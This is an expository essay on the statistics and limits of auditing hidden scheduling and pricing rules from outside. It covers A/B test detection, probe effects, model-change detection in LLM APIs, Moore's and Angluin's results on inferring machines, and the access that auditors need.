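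The accounts have to receive their versions independently of one another. If a site assigns versions by clinic, 299 accounts at one clinic count as a single draw. If it identifies users by a browser cookie, a small file that the site stores on the user's device, 299 accounts in one browser may all get the same version.

An auditor may also encounter a rare version without recognizing it. If 58 accounts get day 10 and one gets day 24, the day-10 slot may just have been briefly taken. The auditor would need 93 accounts for a 95% chance that at least two get a version applied to 5% of accounts, and should then check whether the accounts with unusual dates keep getting them. All 93 must also be accounts that the version would treat differently, so accounts with private insurance would not help detect a version that affects only Medicaid patients.

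### Hotel searches in 2014

More than a decade ago, Aniko Hannak, Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University discovered A/B tests on Expedia and Hotels.com through twin accounts while studying whether 16 online shops and travel sites personalized their results. They ran automated browsers that differed in one respect, such as the operating system, and used a duplicate of each set as a control.

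On Expedia, the control browser and its duplicate got different results, although both identified themselves as running Windows 7. Only 40% of the hotels that appeared in at least one of them appeared in both. Yet browsers with different settings often matched perfectly, and kept matching over time. Without the duplicate, an auditor comparing a Windows 7 browser with a Linux browser might have concluded that Expedia responded to the operating system.

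The researchers suspected that the site was using cookies to assign users to one of three groups. They tested this with a browser that deleted its cookies after every search, which should have made it keep changing groups. It did, with 62% of its results matching the first group, 21% the second, 9% the third and 7% none of them. On 21 April 2014, the site also appeared to reshuffle the accounts among the groups, so an account may not stay in the same group permanently.

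The groups saw different hotels in a different order, and two of them saw more expensive hotels near the top. The researchers found no evidence that either site charged different prices for the same room. Wilson told Science News (2014) that Expedia had confirmed the testing. This makes the inference unusually well supported for one made from outside a system, but it isn't evidence of how either site works now.

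### Instacart's price tests

In September 2025, three US organizations used a simpler design to study the grocery delivery company Instacart: the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the consumer group Consumer Reports and the journalism nonprofit More Perfect Union. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests at Safeway and Target stores in four US cities. In each test, volunteers on a video call or in a conference room put the same 18 to 20 items from one store into their online carts at the same time and sent in screenshots of the prices. Most chose pickup so that delivery costs would not affect the prices. Of the 437 people who reported data, 193 had complete and correct files.

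The volunteers saw more than one price for 74% of the items, and as many as five prices for some. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest difference was 23%. The cart total varied by about 7% on average. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same cart cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly all volunteers fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. This is strong evidence that the software was assigning people to different price lists. If prices had merely changed while people were shopping, the volunteers would have been unlikely to share so few lists.

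Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, roughly 7% of Instacart's figure for annual spending. This is close to an upper limit because it compares a household that always gets the highest total with one that always gets the lowest. Households that moved between groups would gain in some weeks what they lost in others.

Instacart replied that it assigned customers to price tests at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. It said ten retailers took part and most customers saw the standard price. It also said food brands could use behavioural data to decide on discounts and promotions. Target denied any business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added its own charge, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

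On 22 December 2025, Instacart ended all item price tests but maintained that they were unrelated to personal data or individual shopping behaviour. Retailers may still set different prices in different stores, and promotions continue. Consumer Reports says the decision followed political and regulatory moves, including a proposed federal law against some kinds of individual pricing and a reported investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

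### Random tests or personal targeting?

The volunteers' data can partly test Instacart's claim of random assignment. The investigators compared prices by age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart. They found only small differences that were not statistically significant.

How much that result means depends on what size of difference the study could detect. The published shares from a Target in North Canton, Ohio, imply that totals there had a standard deviation of about 2.5%. If the other stores were similar, splitting 193 people into two equal groups would give a roughly 80% chance of detecting a 1% difference. Income or gender is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 7% spread. The study could easily have missed a difference that affected only a small minority.

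The larger weakness is that the investigators could compare people only on what they had asked about. They did not collect shopping histories in the Safeway tests. If the software had used purchases, location or device, the prices could have looked random in a survey of age and income.

Twin accounts would provide a better test. In Seattle, four prices for a box of crackers went to 8%, 8%, 22% and 62% of volunteers. The chance that two people assigned at random would see the same price is 0.08² + 0.08² + 0.22² + 0.62², or about 45%. If prices depended only on attributes that the auditor had copied, twins would always see the same price. If all four pairs in a test matched, that would be fairly strong evidence against random assignment, which would produce this result only 4% of the time. Twins that differed as often as strangers would support Instacart's explanation.

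Even that result would not rule out all targeting. A site could show random prices to most people and personal prices to customers with a long purchase history, which new twin accounts would lack. The auditor can rule out targeting only on attributes that some of the accounts have. The evidence from the 2025 study makes random tests the more likely explanation, but that conclusion still relies partly on the company's denial.

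### Probes that change the scheduler

Auditors can leave bookings unfinished so that probes don't take slots, but an adaptive scheduler may learn from the abandoned searches. If many Medicaid probes view early slots without booking, the software may predict that Medicaid patients rarely book and start offering those slots to others.

A hypothetical booking site shows early slots only to patients whose payer has a booking rate of at least 45%. In a normal month, Medicaid patients make 200 searches and 100 bookings, and private patients make 400 searches and 200 bookings. The table shows what happens when an auditor adds searches that never lead to a booking.

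| Probes added | Medicaid booking rate | Private booking rate | Who sees early slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | both |
| 40 Medicaid | 41.7% | 50% | private only |
| 40 Medicaid and 40 private | 41.7% | 45.5% | private only |
| 40 Medicaid and 80 private | 41.7% | 41.7% | neither |

In the second row, the audit creates the gap that the auditor is looking for. The remedy is balanced abandonment, in which the auditor abandons searches under both payers in proportion to each payer's total. Equal numbers are not enough, because 40 abandoned searches lower the booking rate more among 200 searches than among 400. In the last row, the auditor adds 20% to each payer's searches, which keeps the booking rates equal and removes the false gap.

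But balancing does not restore the original treatment. All patients in the last row lose the early slots, including the real ones. Balancing also fails if the payers' booking rates differ to begin with. If private patients booked after 60% of their searches and Medicaid patients after 50%, adding 20% more searches to each group, none of them followed by a booking, would reduce the rates to 50% and 41.7%, and only Medicaid patients would fall below the cutoff. The scheduler may also learn from an attribute that all the probes share. If every probe poses as a new patient, the scheduler may learn to predict that new patients won't book, and balancing the payers would not prevent this.

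Completing the bookings and cancelling them later doesn't avoid the problem, because the software may learn that such patients cancel. The best protection is to send few probes compared with the site's ordinary traffic. In Berlin, most practices got one abandoned search under each profile, which would hardly affect a booking rate based on hundreds of searches. Repeating a test every week for a year would be more likely to affect that rate.

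The auditor can measure the effect by randomly assigning some clinics one pair of probes a week and others three. If the gap grows faster at the clinics with more probes, the audit is probably contributing to it. But clinics that use the same software may share what it learns, so probes at one clinic could also affect the others.

A scheduler may also adapt to a single account. Hannak and her colleagues found that the travel site Priceline ordered hotels differently for accounts that had clicked on or reserved cheap rooms. An auditor can avoid this problem by using new accounts, but will then learn only how the site treats new users.

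### Schedulers built on language models

A language model could choose or propose slots after reading a patient's request. It might answer the same request differently each time, even with the same calendar and no A/B test. The model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible token and usually draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token.

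At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most likely token, but its answers may still vary. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly change the calculated probabilities. Successive requests may also go to different hardware. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks in August 2025, and the probabilities of the next token fluctuated throughout.

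This weakens the quick test of sending a private search, a statutory one and another private one. If a language model ignored the payer but offered day 4 in 80% of searches and day 30 in the rest, the test would return day 4, day 30 and day 4 by chance 12.8% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8). Ten searches in random order, five for each payer, would be much more convincing. If all five private searches got day 4 and all five statutory searches got day 30, the *p*-value would be 1/252, or 0.4%.

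Such a scheduler's priority rule assigns each slot a probability instead of picking one slot, so the auditor has to estimate those probabilities. If private patients have an 80% chance of an early slot and Medicaid patients have a 60% chance, the auditor needs about 80 searches per payer to detect the difference with 80% power. The control pair becomes essential because it measures how often two identical requests get different answers.

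### Detecting a changed model

A clinic may rent a language model from a provider that can change it without notice. A change to the model may alter the clinic's priority rule without anyone at the clinic doing anything. Researchers have developed several ways to detect such changes through an API, the interface that customers' software uses to send requests to the model.

Chauvin and colleagues detect changes to a model using the log probabilities that some providers return for the most likely tokens. They repeatedly send a one-letter prompt, ask for one token, average each token's log probability and compare the averages from two periods with a permutation test. On models they had altered themselves, this detected changes as small as one step of further training (fine-tuning) on a single example. They estimate that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with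 $146 for an earlier method that compares samples of text.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public, but had no independent record to check these against. Two of the providers they asked did not reply, and two said they couldn't share details. The method also can't tell a new model from new hardware. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the gateway OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

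*You've Changed* (2025) describes a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that needs only the generated text. The test measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. It can also detect a change in the mix of models when a service uses more than one, so it could be useful if a provider moved some of its traffic to a cheaper model.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, also work from text alone. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost tied as the most likely answer. At a temperature of zero, an unchanged model keeps alternating between these tokens, but a tiny change to the model can break the tie and leave only one.

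The researchers find border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. Suppose two tokens are equally likely on each of five such prompts. An unchanged model has a 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% chance of giving the same answer three times in a row on one prompt, but only a 0.1% chance of doing so on all five, if the prompts are independent. Fifteen answers can therefore be enough to detect a change.

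The researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One provider, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes in its public changelog, which showed that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one. This is better corroboration than the 2025 study had, but it covers only one of the eight changes.

Some changes affect only part of the traffic. According to Chauvin and colleagues, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to its model Claude Sonnet 4. By the formula for rare versions, 18 independent requests at the peak would have had a 95% chance of including an affected request, but the sender would still have had to notice that the answer was worse than usual.

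An auditor of appointments can seldom apply these methods directly, because a booking site shows dates rather than tokens and may not disclose which model it uses. Querying the provider separately isn't enough either, because the clinic's own instructions to the model also help determine the slot, and the clinic can change them without changing the model. A new model might also offer every patient the same dates as the old one.

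The idea behind border inputs still works on a booking site. A request that gets an early slot about half the time is more sensitive to a small change in the rule than one that always gets the same answer. An auditor who finds such a request can add it to the fixed panel and watch whether its answers start to settle on one date. Since a busier calendar could have the same effect, the auditor should compare weeks when the same slots were open.

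## What no outside test can settle

An auditor can exclude more candidate rules with more probes, better variation and longer panels, but some rule other than the true one will always fit the results. Edward Moore proved this in 1956 in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, a paper on what an experimenter can learn about a machine from its inputs and outputs.

### Moore's theorem

Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. The current state and the input determine the next state, and each state has a fixed output. In what Moore called a multiple experiment, the experimenter has several copies of the machine, all starting in the same state, and can send each copy a different sequence of inputs.

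The theorem is that for any machine *S* and any multiple experiment on it, other machines would have given the same results, although some further experiment could distinguish them from *S*. Without the last condition the theorem would be trivial, because relabelling the states of *S* would produce another such machine.

Any experiment is finite, so there is a number *k* such that no copy receives more than *k* inputs. The proof adds a counter to *S* to make a second machine that gives the same outputs as *S* for the first *k* inputs and a different output after that. The experiment ends before the difference appears, but one more input would reveal it. If *S* has *n* states, the second machine needs at most *n*(*k* + 2) states, because it tracks the state of *S* and a count from 0 to *k* + 1.

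A scheduler could work the same way. Suppose one clinic offers every patient the earliest open slot. Another does the same for the first 200 Medicaid requests each year, then offers Medicaid patients nothing before day 24. In January, an auditor sends each clinic 100 pairs of probes, and 60 real Medicaid patients also request appointments at the second clinic. That clinic has then received only 160 Medicaid requests, so the auditor sees equal treatment at both. The example is plausible because an annual quota would have this effect. An auditor who sent 300 pairs would discover a quota of 200 but could miss a quota of 500.

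Under the theorem, an auditor could still discover any particular quota by sending enough requests, but no single experiment excludes every possible quota. Some alternatives are also less plausible than others. An auditor can reasonably dismiss a scheduler that changes its behaviour after exactly 10,001 requests for no apparent reason, but that judgement comes from knowledge of clinics and software, not from the dates.

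### Limiting the number of states

A finite experiment can identify a machine's behaviour if the auditor knows that the machine has at most *n* states. If two such machines behave differently, some sequence of at most 2*n* − 1 inputs will produce different outputs. The auditor could therefore send every sequence of 2*n* − 1 inputs, each to a fresh copy of the machine, and only one behaviour would fit all the results. With two kinds of request and 12 states, the auditor would need 2²³ sequences, or about 8.4 million.

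Cleverer methods usually need far fewer tests, but they don't help with a scheduler that works like a combination lock. Such a scheduler might check the payers of the first ten requests each month. If they come in one particular order, such as private, Medicaid, Medicaid and so on, it closes the early slots to Medicaid patients for the rest of the month. Otherwise, it ignores the payer. This scheduler needs only 12 states (ten to track how much of the order has matched so far, one for closed slots and one for normal treatment), but there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible orders. Even an auditor who could make all of the clinic's requests might need 1,024 months, or 85 years, to find the order that closes the slots.

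No clinic would want such a rule, but the example shows that a small number of states doesn't guarantee a quick answer.

### Learning a machine from its answers

Dana Angluin published a much faster method in 1987, but it requires a helper who knows the machine. The learner can ask what output follows any sequence of inputs, or propose a complete reconstruction of the machine. The helper then either confirms the reconstruction or gives a counterexample, which is an input sequence for which it is wrong. The number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

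Suppose a clinic offers appointments on day 24 to patients who missed their last two visits and on day 10 to everyone else. It lets an auditor create test patients with any attendance history. For each history, the auditor checks the current offer and the offer after one more missed visit.

| Attendance history | Offer now | Offer after one more missed visit |
|---|---|---|
| None | day 10 | day 10 |
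| Missed | day 10 | day 24 |
| Missed, missed | day 24 | day 24 |
| Kept | day 10 | day 10 |
| Missed, kept | day 10 | day 10 |
| Missed, missed, missed | day 24 | day 24 |
| Missed, missed, kept | day 10 | day 10 |

Histories with the same pair of answers belong to the same state, so the table contains three states. The current offer alone would not have distinguished a patient with no history from one who had missed a single visit. From any of the three states, a kept or missed visit leads to one of the same three, so the auditor has a complete candidate machine.

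The candidate rule could still be wrong. If the clinic offered day 38 after five missed visits in a row, the table would look the same. Angluin's helper would point this out. An outside auditor has no helper but can run a large set of tests, which guarantee a correct answer only if the auditor knows in advance the maximum number of states the rule could have. An operator could act as the helper without publishing its code, by naming one request that the auditor's reconstruction gets wrong. Northpointe did something similar when it told Rudin and colleagues that COMPAS uses arrests, not charges.

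*CacheQuery* (Vila, Ganty, Guarnieri and Köpf, 2020) applied automata learning to computer processors. A processor keeps some data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When the cache is full, a replacement rule, which manufacturers often don't document, determines which data to discard. The researchers requested data in chosen sequences and timed the responses. Data still in the cache came back faster than data the processor had discarded. From these timings, the learning software reconstructed several rules, including two that nobody had documented.

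This is good evidence that the approach works on real hidden rules, but the conditions were much better than at a clinic. The researchers could return the cache to a known state and repeat a sequence until the timing was clear, while an auditor can't restore a clinic's calendar to an earlier state. Even simple rules can have many states. A cache that discards the least recently used of eight items has to track their order, which takes 8! = 40,320 states.

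A perfect reconstruction would still describe only the scheduler's behaviour. In *Deterministic Automata*, Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996) give an example of two ten-state machines with different internal steps. For every starting state in one machine, the other has a starting state that produces the same outputs for every input sequence. They also prove that merging all states with identical future outputs produces the smallest machine with the same behaviour, and that this machine is unique apart from the names of its states. An auditor with unlimited tests could at best find this smallest machine, while the real software might have many more states and divide the work differently.

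### What stays open at a clinic

However carefully an auditor chooses the probes, several practical questions remain open, including how the scheduler treats requests that nobody has sent. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

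Auditors of schedulers often assume that untested cases follow the same pattern as tested ones. If Medicaid patients get an appointment on day 10 at urgency 7 and at urgency 9, an auditor would probably infer the same for urgency 8, but the clinic might refer patients at exactly that level to a nurse with a separate calendar. A random sample of requests can put a likely upper bound on how common such exceptions are, as with rare versions in an A/B test, but it can't rule them out.

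An audit cannot show how a scheduler behaves under conditions that never arose during the audit. A scheduler might ignore the payer until only two slots are left in the next month, then keep those for private patients. An audit in a quiet spring would find no difference between payers, however many probes it used. The clinic could also change a setting after the last test, so applying the findings to later months requires evidence that the rule has stayed the same. Any system that can recognize testers may also treat them differently from ordinary users.

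No outside test can reveal whether the software company or the clinic set the rule, since reserved slots (b) and separate calendars (e) give identical dates. Comparing clinics provides some indirect evidence. If thirty clinics that use one company's software all keep exactly four of six slots for private patients, the company probably supplied that number as a default, though a clinic that knowingly keeps the default has also made a choice. If the number varies, the clinics more likely chose it themselves.

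Laws that require audits don't always specify what the auditor should test. New York City's Local Law 144, which Cen and Alur discuss, requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools but does not specify whether the audit should cover only the tool or the employer's whole decision process. An audit of scheduling software alone could clear the product even if a clinic had set it up to make Medicaid patients wait.

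The rule's purpose is even harder to infer, because managers with different motives could protect the same four slots. Cen and Alur note that culpability under much of US law depends partly on intent, and that black-box tests can't establish intent.

Even seeing what a system maximizes may not show what its operator intended. Cen and Alur describe how Facebook's news feed, around 2017, gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. This promoted emotional posts, and the company's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook had not intended this result and did not detect it until 2019. Someone who read the formula in 2017 would have known the weight but not whether the company wanted its consequences.

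### One record, two worlds

A regulator may have to decide despite these gaps, for example on whether to approve a new version of a scheduler. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) calculates how often such a decision must be wrong when the audit record fits two opposite answers.

Suppose the new version always ignores the payer in a safe world, but in a harmful world it closes early slots to Medicaid patients once load exceeds 95%. The audit took place at lower load, so its record is the same in both worlds. The regulator can approve the version, hold it back or abstain, and may decide by any procedure, including a coin toss.

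Because the record is the same, each decision has the same probability in both worlds. Let *p* be the probability of approving, *q* the probability of holding back and *r* the probability of abstaining. Approval is a mistake in the harmful world, so the probability of error there is *p*. Holding back is a mistake in the safe world, so the probability of error there is *q*. The three probabilities add up to 1, so *p* + *q* = 1 − *r*, and the larger of *p* and *q* must be at least half of that:

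max(*p*, *q*) ≥ (1 − *r*) / 2.

If the regulator abstains 20% of the time, *r* is 0.2 and the bound is 40%. The table shows three ways to divide the other 80%.

| Regulator's approach | Approve (error in harmful world) | Hold back (error in safe world) | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Lenient | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Strict | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The regulator can choose which mistake to risk more, but can reduce the bound only by abstaining more often. If *r* is 1, the regulator always abstains and so makes no wrong decisions.

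The share of real decisions that will be wrong depends on how common each world is, so the 40% does not measure it. If only one in fifty schedulers with this audit record were harmful, a regulator who approved 80% of them and abstained on the rest would approve a harmful one in 0.8 × 2% = 1.6% of all cases. But the one-in-fifty figure would have to come from other evidence, because the audit record does not favour either world.

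The argument also applies when records differ only occasionally. Suppose the harmful version affects 1% of accounts and the auditor uses 20 independent accounts. The chance that at least one gets the harmful version is about 18%, and otherwise the record is the same as in the safe world. If *d* is the chance of a different record and *r* is the chance of abstaining in the safe world, the larger error probability is at least (1 − *r* − *d*) / 2. With *r* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.18, this bound is 31%.

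Behera and Payal present this as a standard statistical argument they applied to audits. They also built 272 pairs of simulated worlds, some of which involve scheduling. In the scheduling pairs, the visible record covers deadlines and whether the schedule is feasible, but not delayed violations or harm to rare groups. Nine decision procedures gave the same answers in both worlds of every pair, which was inevitable because they received identical records. This result is not evidence of how often real audits face such pairs, and Behera and Payal say their benchmark does not estimate that.

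### Waiting for outcomes

Behera and Payal also test a way to get the missing evidence, which is to monitor what happens to each group after the change. Their monitor estimates a range for each group's rate of harm. It approves the change if the whole range is below a threshold for every group, and rejects it if the whole range is above the threshold for any group. Otherwise it returns no decision. With *G* groups, *n* outcomes in a group and an overall error rate of α, the range extends on each side of the observed rate by

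√(ln(2*Gn*(*n* + 1) / α) / 2*n*).

The range is wide because it must stay valid no matter how often someone checks it. In a test of 18 combinations of group size, missing data and distance from the threshold, the monitor became reliable within 20,000 observations in only four combinations. A less conservative formula that also allows repeated checks did so in nine.

A single clinic would take too long to produce enough data. Suppose a wait of more than 30 days counts as harm, the threshold is 15%, and 10% of Medicaid patients wait that long. With two payers and α = 0.05, the margin falls to 5 percentage points only after about 4,200 Medicaid patients. A clinic with six slots for new patients every two weeks would need 27 years to see that many, even if every slot went to a Medicaid patient. The monitor also relies on outcomes being independent, but patients who request appointments in the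 same busy month tend to all wait a long time. A state Medicaid agency could combine data from many clinics, but the average would not show how any one clinic behaves.

### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than a system's answers to queries. They recommend white-box access, which covers a model's internal workings, and what they call outside-the-box access, which includes code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results. With black-box access alone, auditors have to guess which inputs matter and can't test the parts of a system separately. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

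Much of their case for white-box access comes from neural networks, where researchers can use a model's internal numbers to find failures that ordinary searches miss. Such access would matter for a no-show model or a scheduler built on a language model, but much less for reserved slots, where the whole rule may be a single number in a settings file.

One example from Casper and colleagues applies to almost any scheduler. To find out whether a chatbot panders to users' political views, they suggest checking whether the model's internal state contains the user's politics at all. If it does not, that is stronger evidence against pandering than any set of sample conversations. Similarly, if a clinic's payer field never reaches the software that chooses slots, that software cannot use the field for any request, including untested ones. It could still respond to attendance records or postcodes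 that correlate with the payer.

Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for any meaningful audit because examining the training data or the training procedure can reveal warning signs but can't establish how the finished system behaves. The same data or the same procedure can produce models that behave very differently. Black-box access also protects trade secrets, works for systems with different designs, and lets auditors test situations that have not yet occurred.

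They agree that this minimum is not always enough, and propose using hypothesis tests to decide what else an auditor needs. The auditor starts with a presumption, such as that the clinic ignores the payer when scheduling, and sets acceptable rates of false accusation and missed discrimination. The auditor can then work out statistically what evidence would achieve those rates. The presumption also determines who has to provide the evidence. The auditor has to show a difference if the law presumes equal treatment, but the clinic has to show that there is none if the law presumes unequal treatment.

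If the record would be the same whether or not the presumption is true, no number of further probes of the same kind will bring the error rates down to an acceptable level, and the auditor needs a different kind of evidence.

Casper and colleagues disagree with Cen and Alur less than the title of their paper suggests, since both groups accept that there are things black-box tests can't detect. They differ mainly in how much more access they would normally ask for. Cen and Alur think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, partly because auditors can't design a new procedure for every system.

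Querying a scheduler can't show who set its priority rule or why, but documents can't replace queries, because a settings file may not be the one the clinic uses. The results of a black-box audit are faithful at most to the version, settings and calendar that the auditor tested, so Cen and Alur go too far when they write that such results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice.

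Companies object that wider access could expose their intellectual property. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work through a restricted interface, at a secure site on the company's premises or under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. Most of a scheduler's settings are less sensitive than the internals of a commercial AI model, but its logs may be more sensitive because they contain patients' data.

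### Records that answer the open questions

Most of the open questions have an answer in some record that the clinic or the software company could hold.

| Open question | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the scheduler respond to the payer's name or the fee? | Source code and settings |
| Do untested requests get different treatment? | Source code, or a test copy of the system |
| What happens when the calendar is nearly full? | Decision logs from busy weeks, or a test copy |
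| Which of several queue rules produced the same mean waits? | Decision logs with the time of each request |
| Did the rule change after the audit? | Version history of the software and settings |
| Did the company or the clinic set the rule? | Configuration file, default values and a log of edits |
| Why did they choose it? | Minutes, emails, contracts and internal reports |

A configuration file can distinguish rule (b) from rule (e) if it includes an edit history. Suppose the file reserves four slots per session for private patients. If the company's default was zero and the practice manager changed it to four in March, the clinic made the choice. If the default was four and nobody changed it, the company proposed the rule and the clinic accepted it. An edit from a company technician's account would be harder to interpret, because the technician may have been following the clinic's instructions.

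A decision log records each request, the open slots and the slot the scheduler offered. An auditor who has the log and arrival times can tell a 14-day head start from a lottery, because only the lottery would sometimes put a private patient ahead of a Medicaid patient who asked more than 14 days earlier. The log also covers real patients with long attendance histories, whom an auditor can't imitate.

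The auditor can use ordinary probes to check whether the log is complete. Every probe should appear in the log with the date the auditor received. If an operator had deleted 5% of the entries at random, the chance that 60 probes all remained would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The check would not detect an operator who recognized the probes and deleted only other entries.

A test copy is a separate installation of the same software, with invented patients. It gives the auditor several machines in the same starting state, as Moore's multiple experiment assumes. The auditor can send a private request, restore the calendar and then send a Medicaid request, so no booking can come between them. The auditor can also fill the calendar to 98% without delaying a real patient. Moore's theorem still applies to tests of the copy, but the source code can show whether the program contains a counter or a date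 at which its behaviour changes.

The copy is useful only if it matches the system that patients use. To check this, the auditor can run requests from the decision log through the copy, with the same open slots, and compare the resulting dates with those in the log. If 1,000 randomly chosen requests all get the logged dates, the copy and the live system probably disagree on fewer than 0.3% of logged requests. If the scheduler has a random element, the auditor would have to compare how often each date comes up. A version history can show whether the clinic has changed the software or settings since the copy was made.

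Records about purpose are the least conclusive. Casper and colleagues say that documentation can help explain why developers chose one design over another, and that internal reports show how they responded to problems. If minutes show that a clinic's managers saw a 14-day gap and kept the setting, the managers knowingly accepted the gap. But they may have had different reasons, which the minutes may not record.
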